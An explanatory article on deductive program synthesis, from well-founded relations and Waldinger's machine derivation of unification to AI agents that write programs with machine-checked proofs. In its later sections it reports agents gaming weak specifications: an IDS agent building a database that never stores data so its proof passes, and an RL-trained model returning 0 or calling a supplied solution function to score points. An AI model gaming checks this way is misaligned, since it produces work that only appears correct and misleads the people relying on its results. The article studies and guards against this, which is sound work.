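If the user forgets to require that *d* is positive, the prover can still derive both partial answers, but it cannot prove *n* − *d* < *n*, which is false when *d* is 0. No other well-founded relation helps, because with *d* = 0 the recursive call has the same input as the original call, and nothing is smaller than itself under a well-founded relation.

The prover correctly fails, because the specification now requires a remainder smaller than 0 when *d* is 0, and no natural number is smaller than 0.

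The counting proof fails at the base case instead. Its recursion goes from *n* to *n* − 1 whatever *d* is, so it terminates. But at *n* = 0 it returns a remainder of 0, and the prover has to show that 0 < *d*. If somebody ran both programs on 17 and 0 despite the failed proofs, the subtracting one would never stop, like Hoare's division program. The counting one would stop and return (17, 0), which is wrong because 17 × 0 + 0 is 0, not 17.

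### Building new relations from old ones

The "less than" relation on the natural numbers is rarely enough, because a program's inputs may be pairs, lists or positions in a file. There are two standard ways to build the relation a proof needs.

An induced relation compares things using a function *g*, so that *x* ≺ *y* if *g*(*x*) is smaller than *g*(*y*). For example, it can compare pairs by their first number. An induced relation also suits a program that searches a list of 100 names from front to back. The program looks at position *i* and, if the name isn't there, calls itself on *i* + 1. The input gets larger with each call, so "less than" can't show that the recursion stops, but the number of names left to check, *g*(*i*) = 100 − *i*, gets smaller.

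A relation induced by a function *g* is well-founded if the relation it is induced from is. An infinite descending sequence *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … in the induced relation would give an infinite descending sequence *g*(*a*₀), *g*(*a*₁), *g*(*a*₂), … in the original relation, which has none because it is well-founded.

The lexicographic combination compares pairs the way a dictionary orders two-letter words. The pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) is smaller than (*y*₁, *y*₂) if *x*₁ is smaller than *y*₁, or if *x*₁ = *y*₁ and *x*₂ is smaller than *y*₂. So (2, 1000) is smaller than (3, 0).

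For example, suppose someone has some pound coins and some pennies. At each move they either give away a penny or swap a pound for as many pennies as they like. Both moves make the pair (pounds, pennies) smaller in this sense, so they must eventually run out of money. Nobody can say in advance how many moves that will take, because a single pound may turn into a million pennies.

The general proof follows the example. In a descending sequence of pairs, the first component never goes up and can go down only finitely many times. After the first component's last change, the second has to go down at every step, which cannot continue forever. Waldinger's relation for unification is a lexicographic combination of two induced relations.

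### Finding the relation

Manna and Waldinger leave the relation ≺ undefined when they add the induction hypothesis, so the prover can use the hypothesis before anyone has decided what "smaller" means. The remaining goal is then a condition that ≺ must satisfy. In the division proof, ≺ must make (*n* − *d*, *d*) smaller than (*n*, *d*). The prover can search for a suitable relation among known well-founded relations and the ways of combining them. In 1981, Manna and Waldinger completed a unification proof by hand before they constructed a relation with the properties it required.

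In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Logic and Practice of Programming (LPOP)*, Waldinger describes how a machine could choose the well-founded relation. The relation becomes another unknown in the theorem, and the prover extracts its definition from the proof, just as it extracts the program. But in the experiments he gave his prover, Snark, the finished relation, which he acknowledged was a strong hint. In his later derivation, he still treats the choice as a "eureka" step for a person.

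People can also find it difficult. Associative-commutative unification ignores the order and grouping of terms, so it can match *a* + *b* with *b* + *a*. Waldinger notes that an algorithm for it was published and in use years before 1987, when Fages found a well-founded relation showing that the algorithm always stops.

The prover Vampire avoids the problem by restricting the choice. *Synthesis of Recursive Programs in Saturation* (Hozzová, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2024) uses structural induction, in which a recursive call goes to an immediate part of the input: the previous number for a natural number, the tail for a list, and either subtree for a binary tree. This guarantees termination but excludes some natural algorithms. It rules out the division program that subtracts *d*, for example, though it allows the one that counts up.

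A person deriving a recursive program by induction would normally prove the base case, then the induction step, and combine the two programs. Vampire derives consequences in an order set by its search strategy, so it may never have a separate proof of either case. Hozzová and colleagues therefore put a special term in the answer literal, with one place for the base-case program and another for the step. Vampire fills in these places as the proof proceeds and turns the term into a recursive function at the end.

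One of their examples asks for a number *y* whose half, rounded down, is *x*. The intended program returns double the input:

double(0) = 0

double(*x* + 1) = double(*x*) + 2

Since the specification rounds down, 2*x* + 1 would also be acceptable. Kovács's *Saturation-Guided Inductive Synthesis* uses a version that also requires *y* to be even, which leaves 2*x* as the only answer, and Vampire finds the same program. These programs are very small, but Hozzová and colleagues knew of no earlier automatic method that could produce recursive functions from input-output specifications in full first-order logic.

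### Proving more than the specification asks

Sometimes a true claim is hard to prove by induction even with a suitable well-founded relation, and the solution is to prove a stronger claim. George Pólya called this the inventor's paradox. The stronger claim takes more work to prove at each step, but it also gives a stronger induction hypothesis.

Consider the sums of the first few odd numbers. They are 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on, and they all seem to be squares. Suppose we want a program that takes *n* and returns a number *z* whose square is the sum of the first *n* odd numbers. The induction hypothesis provides a number *k* whose square is the sum of the first *n* − 1. The next odd number is 2*n* − 1, so we need a *z* with

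*z*² = *k*² + 2*n* − 1.

The proof gets stuck here because a square plus an odd number is usually not a square, and the hypothesis does not specify how *k* is related to *n*.

If we also require that *z* = *n*, the hypothesis also gives *k* = *n* − 1. Since (*n* − 1)² + 2*n* − 1 = *n*², the proof succeeds, and the program can return *n*. Any program that satisfies this stronger specification also satisfies the original one.

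The extra strength can also come from generalizing the problem. Manna and Waldinger start from a simple program that reverses a list by reversing its tail and then appending the first element. Each append walks through the list built so far, so reversing 1,000 elements takes about 500,000 steps.

The faster program solves a more general problem. Given lists *l* and *m*, it returns the reverse of *l* followed by *m*:

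reverse(*l*, *m*) = if *l* is empty then *m*, else reverse(tail of *l*, *m* with the head of *l* added in front).

To reverse the list 1, 2, 3, the program starts with an empty *m*. In the recursive calls *m* is "1", then "2, 1", then "3, 2, 1", and the program returns the last of these. Reversing 1,000 elements takes about 1,000 steps. An induction hypothesis that only covered an empty *m* would not apply to the first recursive call, where *m* is no longer empty. Manna and Waldinger mention that their derivation uses generalization, but they don't explain how a prover would find it.

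For a long time, people had to find the stronger claim that an inductive proof sometimes needs. A prover derives consequences from what it already has, and a stronger claim does not follow from a weaker one. There are infinitely many stronger claims to try, and most are false or lead to proofs that get stuck just as badly. Waldinger suggests that a failed proof might at least show how the induction hypothesis would have to change.

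There has been some progress. Boyer and Moore's prover was already famous in the 1970s for generalizing theorems before attempting induction. *Getting Saturated with Induction* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2024) describes heuristics for the same kind of difficulty in Vampire, including ways to use induction hypotheses and recursive definitions to guide the search.

Another approach is to have a language model guess the missing facts in an inductive proof. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) describes prompts for this. One prompt has the model work through the induction step as a person would and turn any step it can't justify into a conjecture. For example, a proof that *x* × *y* = *y* × *x* using the two multiplication rules from the division example needs *y* × (*x* + 1) = *y* × *x* + *y* in its induction step. This looks like one of the rules, but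 the 1 is in the wrong factor, so it requires a separate proof by induction.

In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on computer hardware, where the induction runs over clock ticks. One of their circuits lets two devices take turns. The property to prove is that if the second device is waiting while the first has its turn, the second gets its turn at the next tick. The property is true, but induction fails because the hypothesis allows a state in which both devices have a turn at once. If both were also waiting for another turn, the circuit would take the turn away from both. The circuit can never reach that state, but the proof has to establish this. Adding "the two devices never have a turn at the same time" to the claim is enough for the induction to work.

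Their system prompts a language model for such additions, and a conventional verification tool checks whether they complete the proof. Many of the suggestions were useless because they were invalid code, false or no help to the proof. In one setup, the model received feedback on which suggestions held and could try again, for up to seven rounds. Between them, the setups solved 90% of 109 tasks, including some that leading verification tools had failed to solve. The success rate of any single setup may be lower. A bad suggestion only wastes time, since the tool accepts a strengthening only after proving it.

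These are verification tasks, so the circuit already exists and the added claim only has to be true of it. In synthesis, the added claim becomes part of the specification, and the prover still has to find a program that satisfies it.

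## A full derivation by machine: the unification algorithm

Manna and Waldinger (1981) derived a unification algorithm by hand in *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* and judged that no system at the time could do so automatically. Other researchers later produced partial derivations, with a person guiding the software. In a study last revised in July 2026, Waldinger reports that the prover Snark found a complete proof without further help after he gave it a specification, a large collection of background facts and a well-founded relation. Because he supplied these, the derivation was not fully automatic, and he still describes full automation as a research goal.

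The program fits on a page but is easy to get wrong. Waldinger notes that widely used textbooks contain incorrect unification algorithms and that at least one reasoning system included a faulty version.

### The task

Waldinger's expressions are constants such as *a* and *b*, variables such as *X* and *Y*, and pairs of smaller expressions. Nested pairs can represent any ordinary formula. A substitution is a set of replacements that apply all at once. For example, {*X* → *a*, *Y* → *b*} unifies (*X*, *b*) and (*a*, *Y*), because it turns both into (*a*, *b*).

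Some pairs of expressions have no unifier. Two different constants cannot be unified, because substitution replaces only variables. *X* and (*X*, *a*) cannot be unified either, because whatever replaces *X*, the second expression contains the first and is larger.

The program's third input, the environment, is a substitution that records the replacements found so far. It starts empty. The precondition is that the environment is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The swap {*X* → *Y*, *Y* → *X*} is not idempotent, because the second application undoes the first.

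If the expressions have no unifier, the program must report failure. Waldinger treats failure as a special substitution that turns every expression into the same constant, which he calls the black hole. Failure therefore "unifies" any two expressions, so the specification needs no separate clause for this case. This shortened both the specification and the proof.

### Four conditions on the answer

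The specification has four conditions. Suppose the environment is {*X* → *Y*} and the expressions are *Y* and *Z*. One correct answer is {*X* → *Z*, *Y* → *Z*}. Each wrong answer in the table fails only the condition in its own row.

| Condition | Meaning | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unifier | It makes the two expressions identical. | {*X* → *Y*} leaves *Y* and *Z* different. |
| Extension | It respects the replacements in the environment. | {*Y* → *Z*} no longer makes *X* the same as *Y*. |
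| Most general | Every other substitution that meets the first two conditions only adds further replacements to it. | {*X* → *a*, *Y* → *a*, *Z* → *a*} brings in a needless constant. |
| Reduction | It introduces only variables that the environment introduces or that remain in the expressions after applying the environment. | {*Y* → *X*, *Z* → *X*} brings back *X*, which the environment had eliminated. |

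The third condition also prevents the program from reporting failure when a real unifier exists, since failure is not more general than any ordinary substitution.

Someone who only wants to unify two expressions has no reason to reject the answer in the last row. Waldinger added the reduction condition because he could not otherwise prove that the program stops. Adding it is an example of strengthening a specification to get a stronger induction hypothesis.

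### The program and its branches

Snark's program amounts to the following list of cases. The first one that applies determines the answer.

| Case | Answer |
|---|---|
| The environment is failure | failure |
| The first expression is a proper part of the second | failure |
| The expressions are equal | the environment |
| Neither is a variable, and at least one is a constant | failure |
| Only the second is a variable | swap the expressions and start again |
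| The first is a variable, and the environment would change either expression | apply the environment to both and start again |
| The first is any other variable | the environment, followed by replacing the first expression with the second |
| Both are pairs | unify the left parts, then the right parts |

The third row comes from a short chain of resolution steps. The environment always satisfies the last three conditions, so the only remaining goal is that the expressions are already equal.

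The failure rows share a different goal. Failure automatically satisfies every condition except "most general", which it satisfies only if no ordinary substitution unifies the expressions. Every background fact about expressions that cannot match therefore produces a branch that returns failure. For example, the fact that an expression never matches a proper part of itself produces the occurs check, the test in the second row.

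In the seventh row, the prover builds the answer in steps. It starts with an unknown substitution in the output column and replaces it with two unknown substitutions in sequence. It then finds that the first substitution can be the environment, and that the second can replace the first expression with something still unknown. Finally, that unknown becomes the second expression. The answer is then complete, but the prover still has to establish the other conditions.

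### Recursive calls that stop

Three of the cases make recursive calls, so each call must be smaller than the one that made it. Each call has a set of variables, made up of those in its two expressions and those the environment introduces. Under Waldinger's relation, a call is smaller if its set is a proper subset of the earlier call's. If the two sets are equal, the call with the smaller first expression is smaller. An expression's size is the number of constants and pairings in it, so a variable has size 0 and a constant has size 1.

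Here is the program at work on (*X*, *X*) and (*a*, *Y*):

| Call | Environment | Expressions | Variables in play | Size of first expression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | (*X*, *X*) and (*a*, *Y*) | *X*, *Y* | 1 | make call 2, then call 3 |
| 2 | empty | *X* and *a* | *X* | 0 | return {*X* → *a*} |
| 3 | {*X* → *a*} | *X* and *Y* | *X*, *Y* | 0 | apply the environment, make call 4 |
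| 4 | {*X* → *a*} | *a* and *Y* | *Y* | 1 | swap, make call 5 |
| 5 | {*X* → *a*} | *Y* and *a* | *Y* | 0 | return {*X* → *a*, *Y* → *a*} |

Between calls 3 and 4 the first expression grows from size 0 to size 1, so size alone could not show that the program stops. Call 4 is still smaller under the relation, which compares variables first, because *X* has disappeared. Call 5 has the same variables as call 4 and a smaller first expression.

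This is also why the environment has to be idempotent. If it swapped *X* and *Y*, applying it would never eliminate a variable, and the program could swap them forever.

The most complex part of the derivation concerns two pairs. Snark found this nested call:

unify(unify(environment, left parts), right parts).

The inner call's answer becomes the environment for the outer call. The program was simpler than Waldinger had expected. An algorithm without an environment would typically apply the first answer to the right-hand parts, unify them and then combine the two answers. If the inner call fails, the outer call receives failure as its environment and returns failure, by the first row of the program.

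The nested call is harder to justify because its environment is the output of another call. The prover can rely only on the induction hypothesis, which says that the inner answer meets the specification. The reduction condition guarantees that this answer introduces no variables beyond those already in play, so the outer call has the same variables as the original call or fewer. The outer call is also smaller than the original because its first expression is only the right part of the original one. Without the reduction condition, the induction hypothesis would allow the inner answer to bring back an eliminated variable, as in the last row of the table of conditions.

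### Ten seconds of search

Snark found the proof in about ten seconds. Waldinger does not consider the figure very meaningful, since adding axioms for other algorithms could slow every proof down. The ten seconds also exclude the time he spent preparing the problem.

From the same specification, Snark produced dozens of unification algorithms, and Waldinger chose one that was fairly simple and efficient. He could influence which algorithm Snark found by changing the order in which it ranked the symbols. One order gave a program that tests for a failed environment before the occurs check, and reversing it swapped the two tests. Another change made the program unify the right parts of pairs before the left. The variants he describes are therefore similar, and the number of algorithms is little evidence of whether the method would discover a really different one. Some orders led to longer searches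 or to no proof.

### What Waldinger had to supply

Waldinger says the proof relies on a surprisingly large body of knowledge that was labor intensive to assemble. It includes definitions of expressions, substitutions and generality, as well as many lemmas, which are facts proved in advance for use in the main proof. He compares this to number theory, where nobody proves a difficult theorem directly from the basic axioms.

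One lemma concerns pairs. Suppose one substitution is most general for their left parts, and another is most general for their right parts when the first is the environment. Then the second is most general for the whole pairs. This lemma provides much of the mathematical reason the nested call works. Snark still had to find the call and fit the facts together, but Waldinger had already done much of the reasoning.

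He also tuned the search by hand. Snark uses numerical weights on symbols to decide which row to work on next, and he found suitable weights and orders by experiment. For the main proof, he removed the general rule for replacing equals with equals, because Snark performed better with specific facts about equality. He calls choosing such settings "something of a black art" and suggests that a language model might be good at it.

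Other tools also depend on lemmas. Singher and Itzhaky (2020) report in *Theory Exploration Powered By Deductive Synthesis* that the verification tools Dafny and Leon could not prove from the basic definitions that numbers can be added in any order and grouped in any way without changing their sum. Once a user supplied these two facts, both tools easily proved that (*x* + 5) + *y* = 5 + (*x* + *y*).

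Singher and Itzhaky's system, TheSy, tries to produce lemmas before anyone needs them. It builds expressions from the available functions, looks for pairs that seem equal, discards redundant guesses and tries to prove the rest by induction. It uses each proved equation in the next round. It discovered, for example, that joining the first *i* elements of a list to the remaining elements gives back the original list. TheSy found more lemmas than earlier tools, usually in less time. But it looks only for equations, and many of Waldinger's lemmas are conditional statements, such as the one about pairs.

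The unification algorithm was already known before this derivation. Geoff Sutcliffe, another researcher in automated reasoning, pointed out that Snark itself relies on unification and told Waldinger, "You have achieved precisely nothing!" Waldinger answers that the study exposes problems that other derivations will share, and that the same theory could help produce related programs, such as pattern matchers. A prover might even derive a special unification algorithm for the subject it is working on and use it to finish the proof faster. These benefits are plausible, but he has not yet demonstrated them.

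### A false assertion

Referees of an earlier version of the paper discovered that Snark's proof depended on a false assertion. This cast doubt on the algorithm, because a prover does not check the assertions it is given.

Such a mistake can make a program wrong even if every step of the proof follows the rules. For example, replacing a variable has no effect on an expression in which the variable does not occur. (This is only an illustration, not the error the referees found.) If someone forgot that condition, the prover could omit the occurs check and "unify" *X* with (*X*, *a*) by replacing *X* with (*X*, *a*). The first expression would become (*X*, *a*) and the second ((*X*, *a*), *a*), so they would still differ.

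The false fact could do further damage because it contradicts the others. It implies that replacing *X* with *a* leaves *X* unchanged, while under another fact the result is *a*. A prover can use a contradiction to derive any goal, including the correctness of a useless program.

So the axioms can be wrong even if the specification is exactly what the user wanted. The separate proofs of the lemmas in the current version help guard against this, but those done by hand can contain the same kind of mistake that the referees caught.

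### Amphion and the limits of the method

NASA's Amphion shows that deductive synthesis could be useful in practice. *Automated Software Engineering Research at NASA Ames* gives the example of a space scientist who wants to know when the Cassini spacecraft, in orbit around Saturn, could send an unobstructed signal to the Goldstone station on Earth. Previously, the scientist had to write a Fortran program that called subroutines from a library at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. With Amphion, non-programmers could specify the problem in a diagram, and the system generated the program.

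*The deductive composition of astronomical software from subroutine libraries* (Stickel, Waldinger and colleagues, 1994) describes how Amphion derived these programs with automated deduction. The library already contained the difficult calculations. *Amphion/NAV*, which is about a later system, describes Amphion as essentially producing code that glues library components together.

That restriction was important to its success. Lowry, Philpot and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to Domain-Oriented Software Design Environments* that the rapid growth in the number of possible steps in a general search had prevented fully automatic deductive synthesis. Amphion avoided the problem with search tactics designed for combining subroutines. It still needed a theory of its subject, and *AMPHION* describes building one as an iterative process that required more than one kind of expertise. Once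 the theory existed, scientists could use it for many questions about the solar system.

Most programming lacks this advantage. To synthesize one new program, a company would first have to pay specialists to formalize the program's subject, state the specification and tune a prover. Writing and testing the code is usually much cheaper. Waldinger's method also assumes that a program only computes an output from its inputs, but ordinary software constantly updates files, databases and screens, so the method would need a theory of these as well. These obstacles seem enough to explain why the method stayed rare even though provers improved.

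### Newer provers

Vampire is the main current attempt to automate more of the work. Waldinger notes that its rules resemble Snark's but that it performs many more inferences per second. Hozzová and colleagues added recursive synthesis to it in about 1,100 lines of code. Their method can derive programs for all ten of the small problems they considered, but the implementation derived only five because it supports a limited set of induction formulas.

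The five problems Vampire solved included subtraction, the combined length of two lists and the last element of a list. It did not produce programs for the integer square root, integer division, or the largest element of a list or a tree. Each of these needs a comparison inside the recursive step. The remaining unsolved problem, removing a known ending from a list, needs a second recursive function.

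For the halving problem described earlier, one derivation produced 2*x* + 1, which the specification allows, instead of the intended 2*x*.

Vampire allows recursive calls only on immediate parts of the input, which also rules out the unification program, because that program calls itself on swapped expressions and on expressions that have grown. There is still no completeness theorem for recursive programs either, and Kovács lists the conditions for one as future work.

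## AI agents that write the code and the proof together

Before Snark could derive a page of code, Waldinger had to give it lemmas, a well-founded relation and carefully chosen search settings. A language model can suggest all of these, and the program itself, because it has learned from large amounts of existing code and proofs. Many of its suggestions are wrong, but a proof assistant rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a bad proof wastes only time and money.

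People find it hard to describe precisely what they want from AI-written code, and a language model may produce code that looks right but isn't. The argument for combining AI with proof is that a formal specification addresses the first problem, a machine-checked proof addresses the second, and the model contributes ideas that provers lack. The argument is weaker for the first problem, because somebody still has to turn a vague wish into a formal specification. Most of the systems below start from a specification that a person has already written.

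### The propose-and-check loop

A coding agent usually works like this:

1. It writes a program, or part of one, and a proof that the program meets the specification.
2. The checker accepts the proof or reports an error.
3. The agent reads the error, which often shows the failed step and what remained to be proved.
4. It repairs that step or, if repairs keep failing, returns to an earlier version and tries something else.

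The loop ends when the checker accepts the complete proof or the budget runs out.

In Lean or Rocq, the agent writes the steps of the proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it writes mostly code and hints. The verifier turns these into logical formulas called verification conditions, and an automatic solver tries to prove them.

The most important hints are loop invariants, statements that are true before a loop starts and stay true after every pass. In Hoare's division program, the invariant is *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, which stays true because each pass subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. Finding an invariant is much like finding the right claim for a proof by induction.

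Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a researcher's experience with this loop in 2025, using a much older model than today's. The researcher had Anthropic's agent Claude Code use Lean to formalize a paper about concurrent programs. After several rounds of errors and corrections, the agent's proofs were often complete, and the project reached 2,535 lines. But the researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

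The agent sometimes repeated the same failed repair. The most damaging mistakes were rare misunderstandings that produced no error message. The agent wrote them into comments and later treated the comments as correct. Lean could not detect these misunderstandings because it does not check whether definitions are the intended ones.

### The same theorem without extraction

In program extraction, the program comes out of the proof. A coding agent can write the program first and prove it correct afterwards, or develop both together. In each case the finished theorem is:

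for every allowed input *a*, Q(*a*, *f*(*a*)).

If the proof also shows that *f* stops, the guarantee is exactly as strong as one from deductive synthesis. The theorem implies that every allowed input *a* has a suitable output, with *f*(*a*) as the witness.

Unlike a proof used for program extraction, the agent's proof need not be constructive. Suppose a proof has two cases, one in which infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 and one in which only finitely many do, and shows that the program is correct in both. Extraction could turn that case split into a test that no one knows how to carry out. The split is harmless if the program already exists and doesn't contain the test.

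The two methods also fail differently. In Manna and Waldinger's tableau, even an unfinished derivation contains correct partial answers. An agent, by contrast, can write a complete program that is wrong, or a correct one that it can't prove correct, and someone who sees only the code can't tell which it is.

### Writing program and proof in small steps

Agents often finish a program before starting on its proof, so they may discover late that their design makes the proof very hard. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents IDS, a system in which a coding agent develops the program and proof together in Rocq. "Inductive" refers to learning from failed attempts, not to mathematical induction.

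IDS relies on typed holes, which are placeholders for missing pieces. A hole in the program states what kind of data belongs there, and a hole in the proof states what remains to be proved. Rocq can check that everything around the holes fits together. The agent has three ways to move forward:

- **Define:** write or extend part of the program.
- **Prove:** replace a hole in the proof with an actual proof.
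- **Decompose:** state a helper lemma, use it now and prove it later.

After an error, the agent can repair the failed step or revert to an earlier state. It typically reverts when the same error has occurred three or more times.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a function that takes a list and a number *n* and must return "true" exactly when every element of the list is less than *n*.

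| Step | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate the empty list from a list with first element *x* | The theorem follows by induction from two unproved lemmas |
| 2 | For the empty list, return "true" | Prove the first lemma |
| 3 | For other lists, test whether *x* < *n* | Split the second lemma into two cases |
| 4 | If *x* < *n*, call the function on the rest of the list | Prove this case from the induction hypothesis |
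| 5 | Otherwise, return "false" | Prove the last case |

At step 5 the agent first tried another recursive call, which would skip the element that is too large. The program would then return "true" for the bound 3 and a list containing only 5. The proof failed, so the agent replaced the call with "false".

This looks much like a derivation by Manna and Waldinger, except that their rules build the output from the proof, whereas the agent guessed the output and then found that the proof didn't work.

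A file with holes can pass the check even if the design cannot work. For example, a counter that should go up by 1 at each step might store only "yes" or "no", which it reports as 1 or 0, so it can never report 2. Rocq would still accept the file as long as the proof that the counter goes up by 1 was left as a hole, and the agent would discover the problem only when it tried to fill the hole.

IDS therefore checks whether the number of holes is falling. If the agent gets stuck on one proof, a second language-model agent suggests lemmas. If the whole approach seems to be failing, the second agent reads the record of earlier attempts and proposes a new design.

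### Rules against cheating

The agent may not change the specification, because it could replace a difficult requirement with one that is always true. It must also fill every hole, and it may not add axioms, because it could use one to assume that the program is correct.

These rules are not quite enough. In one run without the final audit, the agent wrote a database in which the test for whether to apply a write always returned "false". The database never stored anything, so it never violated the specification, and Rocq accepted the proof. The specification was weak because it allowed a program that its authors would have rejected.

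A final audit looks for such cases with an ordinary script rather than a language model. The script checks for leftover holes and axioms and for four kinds of vacuous solution, such as a theorem about an empty set of cases or an update that throws away its data. Agarwal and colleagues compiled these patterns from cheating they had seen, so the audit could miss a new trick.

### Seven distributed databases

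The main test was to build key-value stores (simple databases that save each value under a name) with copies on several machines. Messages between the machines can arrive in many orders, and each specification requires the store to give users some kind of consistency despite this.

Agarwal and colleagues compared IDS with Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's agent Codex (running GPT-5.4). Both models are now outdated. Each system had the same budget and three attempts for each specification. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

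| Guarantee | Codex | Claude Code | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users see their own latest writes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A user's writes take effect in order | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A user's later reads never go back in time | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody sees a change before the changes it depends on (published version) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The same guarantee (new version) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The same guarantee, only for chosen topics | 0 | 0 | 3 |

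IDS solved all seven specifications, while the ordinary agents solved two each. A specification counted as solved after at least two successes. IDS mainly used Codex as its underlying agent, so the improvement came from how the system organized the work. Each specification took IDS 6.8 hours and cost $106 on average.

The published specification comes from Chapar, a 2016 project whose proof took experts 9 to 12 months. IDS finished in 10 hours, with 3,037 lines of Rocq and 79 lemmas. Chapar's work was already public, so the model may have learned from it, but ordinary Codex failed on the same specification. The comparison also leaves out the work of writing the specification. For the other databases, the team and an expert wrote 1,018 lines of specifications.

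On the Chapar problem, IDS first stored the whole state of each machine as one object. The proof then had to cover every name and message at once, and it stalled. IDS abandoned the design and gave each name its own small record, which split the proof into manageable cases. The finished database handled up to three times as many operations per second as one of Chapar's two handwritten versions.

This freedom to redesign seems to have mattered a lot. When Agarwal and colleagues made IDS settle the program before starting the proof, it succeeded in 4 of 21 attempts instead of 20. Detailed error messages mattered even more, since IDS succeeded just once when its only feedback was "accepted" or "rejected".

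They also asked Codex to write four of the databases without a proof. For each, it wrote 100 candidates and chose the best. When Codex worked from the formal specification, only one of the four chosen programs passed a difficult test and was later proved correct. When it worked from a paragraph of English, none did. Three of the programs that failed had passed the test, but IDS found no proof for them within its budget, so some may still have been correct.

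Ordinary agents did much better on small programs. On VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, Codex solved 136, Claude Code 149 and IDS 176. The agents received the specifications in this experiment, whereas in *Clever* (2025), another set of Lean tasks, the model has to write the specification too. Building program and proof together seems to help most when the proof is too large to write in one go.

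### Tests, solvers and proofs in one tool

The choice of tool also affects how much proof an agent must write. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of those in Dafny, where a solver does much of the proving, and for 27% of those in Lean. The task sets differed and the models are now old, so the figures give only a rough comparison of the languages.

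Lean can express arguments that are beyond Dafny's solver, so it would be useful to have both automatic solving and step-by-step proof. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) presents LeetProof, a system built for this purpose. It uses Velvet, a verifier inside Lean that combines random testing, automatic solvers and step-by-step proofs.

LeetProof first writes a specification and tests it. It then writes a program with loop invariants, again testing them on random inputs. It attempts a proof only after these tests. A test can reject a false invariant with far less effort than a failed proof can.

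In one example, the program checks whether a list of numbers is a sorted list that has been rotated, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. It counts the places where a number is followed by a smaller one, treating the first number as the one after the last. This list has only one such drop, from 4 to 1. The list 2, 1, 3 has two, from 2 to 1 and from 3 back to 2, so it is not a rotated sorted list.

The key invariant is that the counter equals the number of drops in the part examined so far. When Feng and colleagues changed "equals" to "is less than", a random test immediately found a counterexample. With the right invariants, Velvet generated 18 verification conditions for this program. Automatic tools proved 14, which left four for a language model.

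Feng and colleagues tested LeetProof on 50 LeetCode programming exercises. The comparison system used the same specifications but had the model write an ordinary Lean function and its proof directly. Using GPT-5.2 (an older model) at $5 per problem, LeetProof completed 28 programs and proofs, against 17 for the direct method. The researchers had used 15 of the problems while developing LeetProof. On the other 35, LeetProof completed 23 and the direct method 16.

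With Claude Opus 4.6, also an older model, LeetProof completed 10 of 25 and the direct method completed 7. Opus 4.6 cost more to run, so $5 covered less work.

Aristotle, a specialized AI prover, completed all 18 of LeetProof's unfinished proofs, so wrong programs weren't the reason they had been left unfinished. It also completed 23 of the direct method's 30 unfinished proofs. This brought the totals to 46 for LeetProof and 40 for the direct method, which suggests that part of LeetProof's advantage is lower cost and that better provers could narrow the gap.

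The direct method was sometimes easier. One exercise is to reverse the letters in a text and leave all other characters in place. A recursive function can skip the other characters, while LeetProof's loop moves inward from both ends and needs a complicated invariant.

Velvet lets the user decide whether the proof must show that the program stops. Without that part, the certificate establishes only partial correctness.

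### Filling in single statements

An agent can also do a much smaller part of the work. In correctness-by-construction, a person starts with a specification and uses fixed rules to divide it into smaller ones, until each describes a single step of the program. The person chooses the loops and case splits, and a verifier checks that each division is valid.

Suppose a program is looking for the largest number in a list. It has examined the first *j* numbers, and the largest of them is at position *i*. If the next number, at position *j*, is larger, the statement "*i* = *j*" makes *i* the position of the largest number so far.

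Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, in *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, collected 57 small specifications of this kind from 15 Java methods. They gave each one to four language models ten times and checked the answers with the KeY verifier. They also tried the existing synthesis tool for this method, which uses a solver to search for a suitable statement.

| System | Verified, all 57 tasks | Verified, the 6 tasks the older tool could do |
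|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 50 of 60 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 60 of 60 runs |
| Grok 4.3 | 69% | 60 of 60 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 59 of 60 runs |
| Older synthesis tool | 11% | 6 of 6 tasks |

The older tool scored low mostly because it cannot change the contents of an array or call another method, and most of the tasks required one or the other. Every answer it gave was correct. It also isn't a prover of the Manna and Waldinger kind, so the comparison is weak evidence of what deductive synthesis could do.

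The models had only one try per run and never saw the verifier's errors. In 41% of the failed runs, they returned no code at all. In another 14%, the code was correct but KeY could not verify it, mostly because of a recursive call to a factorial function. Asking again would not have helped much, because on most tasks each model either succeeded in all ten runs or failed in all ten.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

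A verifier can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier can provide the scores, so nobody has to write example answers.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on programming tasks in Dafny. A verified program earned 1 point, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. On problems held back from training, the average score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

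Much of this apparent progress came from the model exploiting flaws in the specifications. One specification required only that the answer be at least 0, so the model learned to return 0. Another asked for the usable area of a farm and included a function that already calculated it. The model called that function, which gave the correct answer but taught it nothing about solving the problem. Declaring the function non-primitive, as Waldinger would have done with "prime", would have stopped the model from calling it.

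Tan then used another language model to remove many of the tasks that had weak specifications or gave away the answer. Training became much harder, and the score on held-out problems peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end.

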